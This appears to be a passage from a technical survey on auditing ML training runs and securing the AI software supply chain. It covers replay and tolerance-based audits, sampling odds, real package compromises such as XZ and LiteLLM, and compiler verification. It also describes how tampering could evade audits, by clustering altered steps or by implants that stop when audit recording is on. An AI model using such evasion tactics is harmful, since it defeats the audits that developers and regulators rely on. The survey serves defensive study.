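Verde is a way to settle disputes between providers. A client gives the same training job to two providers and compares their final hashes. If the hashes differ, a referee compares the providers' checkpoint hashes to find the first interval in which the runs disagree. The providers rerun that interval, recording more often, until the referee can narrow the disagreement to a single step and then to a single operation within it. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

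Verde guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest. A developer could run the same training on two makes of chip and use Verde's search to find the first operation on which they disagree, which would show investigators where to look.

Making different hardware round identically slows training. *Verde* reports that large matrix multiplications took about 35% longer on one GPU and 60–70% longer on another, although its introduction puts the increase below 30%. Training a Llama model with one billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. The 2025 version worked only in 32-bit precision with one GPU per provider, and the researchers measured its speed only on Nvidia hardware.

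Donaghy and colleagues went considerably further in September 2026 when they released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights that they trained from scratch on a cluster using RepOps. An auditor can repeat any training step bit for bit on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary Intel-type or ARM processor. To make this possible, the team also fixed the order in which the machines combine their gradients and made the data order independent of the number of machines.

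Open-1B is the best evidence so far that exact audits can work across hardware from different makers. The team published checkpoints every 100 steps, so an auditor may have to replay up to 99 steps to reach a particular step. They want volunteers to divide the steps among themselves. A single final hash fixes what the team claims about the training, but auditors still have to replay the steps to confirm it, even though the team writes that the hash "definitively proves" how they trained the model. Gensyn, the company behind both RepOps and Open-1B, is building a network that rents out untrusted GPUs, so it has a commercial interest in this method.

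### Accepting small differences

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) let each chip run its normal, fast software. They ran each model on four types of Nvidia GPU to measure how much honest results differ at every operation, then set the allowed difference at three times the largest they saw. If a result differs by more than that, a search similar to Verde's finds the operation responsible.

The researchers tested whether an attacker could change a model's answer by making many small alterations, each within the limit. None of the attempts on three models succeeded, even with limits three times looser, and 1,000 honest inputs caused no false alarms. Limits calculated from rounding theory were weaker. On Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, attacks succeeded up to 2.4% of the time with one version of these limits and 12.6% with a looser one.

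These tests cover only finished models answering single inputs. Yao and colleagues suggest extending the method to training, but a small error that is harmless in one answer could add up over thousands of training steps.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a tolerance to training. Its system, AFTune, is for clients who pay to fine-tune a model whose weights the provider keeps secret. AFTune divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps, and the provider gives the client hashes of the values at the edges of each block.

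The client later picks blocks to check. A trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that can prove which program it is running, recomputes them and reports only whether the results match the originals. The check runs on an ordinary processor, so it could expose a GPU that miscalculated.

AFTune compares the overall size of the error in a set of weights with the size of the weights. This comparison could miss a change concentrated in a few weights. If a layer has 16 million weights of equal size and an attacker doubles 30 of them, the measured error is $\sqrt{30/16{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.14%. TAO also checks the largest individual error, so it would be more likely to detect such a change.

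| Method | Comparison | Largest model trained in the tests | Extra time | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Exact | GPT-2, 117 million weights | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor | 18–96 MB per step |
| Arun and colleagues | Exact | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 67–374% | Hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes of checkpoints for an 8-billion-weight model |
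| Yao and colleagues | Within limits | None; tested on answers only | 0.3% | One short record per answer |
| Jin and colleagues | Within limits | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 11–36% for language models | 131–304 GB per 2,048 examples for language models |

### How many steps to check

Suppose an attacker altered a share $p$ of the steps and the auditor checks $n$ steps at random. The chance of finding at least one altered step is

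$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 0.1% of steps are altered, recomputing 1,000 randomly chosen steps has a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, and recomputing 3,000 has a 95% chance. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is altered, recomputing 1,000 steps has a 1% chance of finding it.

These figures assume that the auditor chooses the steps after the developer hands over the records, that the attacker can't predict the choice, and that an exact comparison reveals any change to a checked step. They also assume that each check starts from the state just before the chosen step.

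Real attacks may need to alter very few steps. DeepVenom, the memory attack described earlier, planted backdoors with 11 to 49 bit flips. If each flip fell in a different step of a 100,000-step run, 1,000 checks would catch the attack only 10% to 39% of the time.

An auditor who replays whole intervals between checkpoints is less likely to detect altered steps if they are close together. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, 1,000 steps make up ten intervals. The auditor still has about a 63% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered steps if they are scattered at random through the run, but only a 1% chance if they all fall within one interval. Jin and colleagues likewise conclude that an attacker should concentrate changes in as few blocks as possible.

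The auditor could instead focus on steps that look unusual. Xia, Xu and Wang rank steps by how much the loss and the weights changed. In 200-step runs of a model with seven billion weights, the steps they ranked as most unusual included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 steps in which the provider had skipped the update.

The system replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. On a smaller model, targeted checks cut the audit time by 49% and 67% for two learning-rate attacks but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. The researchers set the number of checks knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A supplier that knows the ranking rule can make its tampering look ordinary, so random checks are safer against a deliberate attack.

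The auditor can choose most steps to replay at random, but should always replay the last ones and check that the released file matches the final record. AiSpy hides its stolen settings in the weights at the end of training.

### Finding a small bias among rounding differences

An exact comparison detects even one wrong bit in a checked step. If the auditor instead allows a tolerance, a bias much smaller than normal rounding differences will pass almost any single comparison, and the auditor can find it only by averaging many comparisons.

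Suppose honest differences between two chips average zero and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a trojan adds a constant bias $b$. The average of $n$ independent comparisons has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For the bias to equal four standard errors, the auditor needs

$$n = 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

comparisons. If the bias is one hundredth of the noise, that is 160,000. An auditor who knew the direction of the bias and raised the alarm above two standard errors would then miss it about 2% of the time, with a similar rate of false alarms. A bias half as large would need four times as many comparisons.

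One training step produces millions or billions of numbers, but it may not provide 160,000 independent comparisons, because many of those numbers depend on the same inputs and so have related rounding errors. Chips without a trojan may also differ in a consistent direction, for example if one always turns tiny values into zero. More comparisons would then make the auditor more certain that the chips differ without showing whether a trojan is the cause. These problems are a strong argument for exact comparison, since a small constant bias can shift the weights more than larger random errors do.

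### Proofs instead of reruns

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or the weights. The auditor checks a short proof instead of repeating the work. If the proof covers the whole training step, a chip that computed the step incorrectly couldn't produce a valid proof without breaking the cryptography.

The main obstacle is still the amount of computation that proofs require. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on a batch of 16 examples, for an image network with about 10 million weights. Arun and colleagues cite the same work but give the time as about 15 minutes. Even at that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. Arun and colleagues estimate that proofs require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original work being proved.

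The newer systems VFT (2025) and VeriLoRA (2026) prove that fine-tuning was done correctly when it trains only a small add-on to a language model. Jin and colleagues write that proofs require too much computation for VeriLoRA to handle other kinds of training. Yao and colleagues write that most proof systems replace floating-point numbers with integers or something similar, so a developer might have to change the training to suit the proof.

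### What defeats the audit

Repeating a training step reveals tampering only if the two systems behave differently. If both use a library with malicious loss code, they will compute the same wrong gradient and their weights will match. The same can happen with two chips that contain the same licensed circuit block. A trojan in that block that responds to a marked training image would activate on both chips, because the auditor replays the same image.

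Arun and colleagues acknowledge that providers must be unlikely to suffer related faults. Their method makes this harder in one respect, because both sides have to run RepOps. But a second team could write its own version that follows the same rounding rules, and any difference between the two versions' results would be suspicious.

An implant could also detect an audit and stop tampering. If the developer turns on detailed recording only for runs it plans to audit, a malicious runtime could check for the recording software and tamper only when it is absent. The developer should therefore record every run in the same way and choose which parts to check after the run ends. Jin and colleagues warn that audits during training can reveal how the client chooses its samples, which helps an attacker guess which blocks are safe to alter.

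The auditor also shouldn't rely on the suspect chip's own reports. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, propose chip features that would let outsiders verify claims about a training run. These features could help a regulator check a developer's claims, but a malicious chip maker could falsify the reports.

The audit also misses tampering that happens before the first record. GradLock copies private images into a network's starting weights, and a replay that begins from those weights would not detect the change. The auditor should therefore regenerate the starting weights from the committed seed with independent software. Replaying the run can't reveal a backdoor that comes from poisoned examples in the recorded dataset or that was already in a public model before the developer fine-tuned it.

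The audit also covers nothing after the last recorded weights. Rounding the model to fewer bits, compiling it and running it on another chip all happen later, so each of these stages needs its own check for tampering.

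## Verifying packages, compilers and builds

Repeating a training step on other hardware won't expose a malicious package if both systems load it. Developers also have to check where their software came from and whether it matches the source code that reviewers read. Attackers have already put malicious code into several packages that AI developers use.

### Packages that attackers have compromised

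In December 2022, someone exploited PyTorch's nightly builds, which are test versions released daily. These builds relied on torchtriton, PyTorch's copy of the Triton kernel compiler, which PyTorch kept on its own server. The attacker uploaded another package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and the installer gave PyPI's version priority. PyTorch announced on 31 December that the package sent out SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. The attacker had replaced part of a compiler but used it only to copy files. Anyone who installed a nightly build on Linux with the standard installer between 25 and 30 December could have received the package. PyTorch learned of the problem on 30 December but didn't name who reported it. According to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the package's creator denied malicious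 intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

The XZ Utils backdoor took much longer to prepare. XZ is a compression library found on many Linux systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* recounts how a contributor called Jia Tan gradually gained the maintainer's trust during 2022 and was adding code directly by the end of that year. Versions released in early 2024 contained a backdoor into servers that use SSH, a common method of remote login. Freund (2024) exposed it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release. He had noticed SSH logins using a lot of processor time and a memory-checking tool reporting errors.

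In December 2024, an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a package for training and running the YOLO image-recognition models. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how the attacker tampered with a cache of files that the project's build service reused, so the official release process produced malicious packages. The attacker later used an old access token to upload two more versions directly. The payload mined cryptocurrency. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first malicious version was available for about 12 hours. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reports that the company's founder confirmed on GitHub that someone had injected code into the release process.

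LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the compromise of the LiteLLM package to 24 March 2026, though Rahaman and colleagues date it to 2024. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its release process that attackers had already compromised. The attackers used stolen access to upload two versions of the package that collected passwords and cloud keys. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports that Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the attack. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* adds that the malware had accidentally crashed his firm's system by starting more and more copies of itself.

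LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the index. LiteLLM's own notice also covers people who installed the package more than five hours after the upload.

Another attack on a training library followed in April 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) reproduces Lightning AI's notice that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning contained code that appeared to steal credentials. Lightning AI had not yet established the cause in May, but *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) attributes the attack to a leaked access token. PyTorch Lightning runs the training loop, so malicious code there could probably have reached the gradients, as AiSpy does.

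Attackers targeted LiteLLM a second time on 21 October, again seeking credentials. On 17 November, attackers put a credential stealer into Microsoft's Agent Framework, which developers use to build AI agents rather than to train models. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) credits three security companies with detecting it. PyPI quarantined the first malicious version after 31 minutes and a second after about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

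Investigators have not reported altered training in any of these cases. The malware stole data, mined cryptocurrency or gave attackers access to servers. Several of these attacks were discovered because they crashed a machine or slowed it down. A package that only changed gradients might do neither, so these cases don't show how soon anyone would notice tampering with training. Attackers could also use stolen credentials to reach a model later. The Microsoft stealer, for example, copied credential files for Hugging Face.

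### What each safeguard proves

Software publishers and their customers have four main ways to check a package. Each answers a narrow question.

| Safeguard | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved this exact file | Whether the key holder is honest and still controls the key |
| Provenance record | Which build service and source produced the file | Whether someone tampered with the source or the build |
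| Component list | Which packages and versions the software contains | Whether those packages are clean |
| Reproducible build | The file matches the given source code | Whether the source code is malicious |

None of these checks proves that the source is benign. XZ is the clearest example for signatures. Larhzu, XZ's original maintainer, reports in the notice *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed the backdoored release files. The signatures correctly identified the publisher, but the publisher should not have been trusted.

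Provenance records were only partly helpful in the Ultralytics case. The official process had built the first two malicious packages, so their records were genuine, and investigators knew to look for tampering in the source or the build. The two versions uploaded with the old token had no records, which was a warning sign. PyPI noted that installers could eventually check for missing records automatically.

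A genuine provenance record can also make a bad package look safer. Uganda's computer emergency response team, CERT.UG, reports that in May 2026 attackers produced the first malicious packages on the JavaScript index npm to have valid provenance at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used scale for build security. Nesbitt explains that signing comes last, so an attacker who tampers with any earlier step can still get a valid signature.

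The same campaign compromised Mistral's Python package. Nesbitt attributes this to a tampered build cache, while Mistral (2026) reports that its investigation found an infected developer device.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in the October attack on LiteLLM, the build record for the container image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) named its source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". A program that compared the record with the expected name would have rejected the image, but a person could easily overlook the hyphen. Requiring a second person to approve the release didn't help, because the attacker had access to three engineers' accounts and used one to start the release and another to approve it.

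A component list is most useful after someone has discovered an attack. It lets a company find every machine with an affected version, including those where another package installed LiteLLM automatically. But before Freund discovered the backdoor in XZ, a list would have shown the backdoored version as an ordinary component.

An auditor can often check a package written entirely in Python by comparing the published files directly with the source. LiteLLM did this after the March attack for every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. The attackers hadn't changed the source on GitHub, so the same comparison would have exposed their two uploads.

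Compiled packages are harder to verify because an auditor has to rebuild them and get identical bits. The auditor also has to start from the right source. Part of the XZ backdoor was in the release files but not in the public code repository. Rebuilding XZ from the release files would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, but comparing those files with the repository would have revealed the extra code.

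Customers can also fix the exact version and hash of each package, or refuse releases that are only a few days old. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version, and gives three days as an example of a waiting period. A three-day wait would have protected customers from both LiteLLM attacks and the Microsoft one, but not from the XZ attack. Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem first, which is less likely for malware that quietly alters training.

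### Wheeler's test for a compiler

A reproducible build still depends on the compiler that performs it. If the compiler contains Thompson's self-copying backdoor, everyone who rebuilds the software with it will get the same compromised result. In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler to test the first for such a backdoor.

Let $A$ be the binary of the compiler under test and $S$ its published source. Let $T$ be a different compiler that can also compile $S$, and write $C(S)$ for the program that compiler $C$ produces from $S$. In the simplest case, where the compiler was built with its own current version, the test has four steps:

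1. Compile $S$ with $A$ and confirm that the result is identical to $A$. This shows that the build is repeatable.
2. Compile $S$ with $T$ to get a new compiler, $A_1 = T(S)$. Its bits will differ from those of $A$ because $T$ generates different machine code, but it should behave as $S$ describes.
3. Compile $S$ again, this time with $A_1$, to get $A_2 = A_1(S)$.
4. Compare $A_2$ with $A$ bit by bit.

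If $A$ is honest, $A$ and $A_1$ are two versions of the same program, so they should produce the same output from the same source. Therefore $A_2 = A_1(S) = A(S) = A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's backdoor, an honest $T$ should not add it to $A_1$, so $A_2$ will be clean and differ from $A$.

The test requires $T$ to translate $S$ correctly and to have no backdoor that affects the compiler being tested. $T$ can be slow, and it can even contain other malicious code. To evade the test, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in compatible ways. The auditor also has to trust the machine that runs the test and the program that compares the files.

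A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because it might come from a build date in the binary or the order in which the machine read the files. Wheeler applied the method to a small C compiler in 2005 and to the much larger GCC in his 2009 doctoral dissertation.

### Applying the test to machine learning compilers

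An ordinary C++ compiler builds most of TVM and XLA, which don't compile themselves. A self-copying backdoor like Thompson's would therefore have to be in the C++ compiler, and Wheeler's test can check that compiler for it.

A customer could then check the machine learning compiler in a similar way. They would build TVM from reviewed source with the trusted C++ compiler, give this copy and the official copy the same model, and compare the compiled programs. If TVM always gives the same output for the same input, the programs should match. A version of ImpNet hidden in the official binary would make them differ. The comparison would miss a version contributed to TVM's source, because both copies would add the same branch.

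Automatic tuning makes such comparisons harder. A compiler may time many versions of a kernel on the chip and keep the fastest. If two versions are almost equally fast, small timing variations determine which one it keeps, so two compilations can produce different programs even without tampering. The developer can save the compiler's choices and reuse them in the second compilation, provided the auditor also checks that the genuine compiler could have made each one.

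The compiler's output also depends on the chip. An auditor can't usefully compare a program compiled for an Nvidia H100 bit by bit with one compiled for an AMD chip, so both compilations have to target the same model of chip with the same settings. The auditor doesn't always need to own the chip, because a compiler can usually generate code for hardware it isn't running on, but tuning the code normally requires the chip itself.

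Closed components are the largest obstacle. Triton and many other tools translate kernels into Nvidia's intermediate language, PTX, which Nvidia's assembler turns into machine code. Nvidia doesn't publish the assembler's source, so an auditor has no $S$ to compile. Nvidia's driver can also translate PTX into machine code on the customer's machine just before the kernel runs, in which case the file the auditor compared doesn't contain the machine code that runs.

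### Signing and rebuilding in practice

The Python packages that AI developers rely on vary in how securely they are published. Nesbitt found about 56,000 code repositories that use the standard GitHub tool for publishing to PyPI. Only about 22% had switched to trusted publishing, which replaces stored passwords with short-lived ones tied to a particular release process. The other 44,000 or so still had a long-lived token that an attacker could steal, as apparently happened to PyTorch Lightning. LiteLLM has signed its container images since version 1.83.0, but signatures offer less protection against attacks that go through the release process, as the October attack did.

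Even careful projects may not control everything that goes into a build. Nesbitt examined cibuildwheel, a tool that about 2,700 publishing workflows use to build Python packages. It downloads versions of Python and other tools from seven outside hosts without checking them against known hashes. Two people who rebuild a package on different days could therefore build it with different tools, and a compromised host could give both the same malicious tool.

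PyTorch and JAX are open source, so a developer can build either from code it has reviewed. A build for Nvidia GPUs still normally calls cuBLAS and cuDNN, which Nvidia distributes as finished binaries. Outsiders can check Nvidia's signature or hash for these files, but can't confirm that they match any source code. That check protects adequately against an impostor, but not against a malicious employee with access to Nvidia's release process. DeepSeek reduced the amount of closed code in its training by replacing cuBLAS with its own library, although it still needed Nvidia's assembler to build its kernels.

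### Checking each translation

An auditor can also use translation validation, which checks the compiler's output without trusting or rebuilding the compiler. For each compilation, a separate program tries to prove that the compiled version computes the same function as the original, usually by using a solver to search for an input on which their outputs differ.

Trying to prove that a compiled model gives the same output as the original on every input could expose a backdoor without anyone guessing the trigger. The ImpNet backdoor changes the output only when the trigger is present, so any input for which a solver found a difference would contain the trigger, and the auditor could see what it looks like.

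Rounding makes the proof difficult to set up. A validator that requires identical bits will reject legitimate compilers that reorder additions, while one that treats the numbers as exact will accept the kind of change that activates the backdoors Chen and colleagues designed. A validator could instead prove that the two outputs always stay within a small distance of each other, but the label could still change when two scores are nearly tied.

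Researchers have built validators for parts of machine learning compilers. In 2022, Bang and colleagues published a validator for MLIR, a framework for building compilers. It represents floating-point operations abstractly to keep the solver's task manageable. *TensorRight*, a 2025 system, proves that many of XLA's rules for rewriting model graphs are correct for arrays of any size. It could expose a malicious rule in XLA's source, but not a tampered XLA binary that ignored the rules, because it checks only the rules, not each compiled program.

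To protect training, a validator would also have to check the code for backpropagation and the weight update, all the way down to machine instructions. A proof that stops at PTX doesn't cover Nvidia's assembler, so the auditor would have to recompute training steps on another manufacturer's hardware to catch tampering there.
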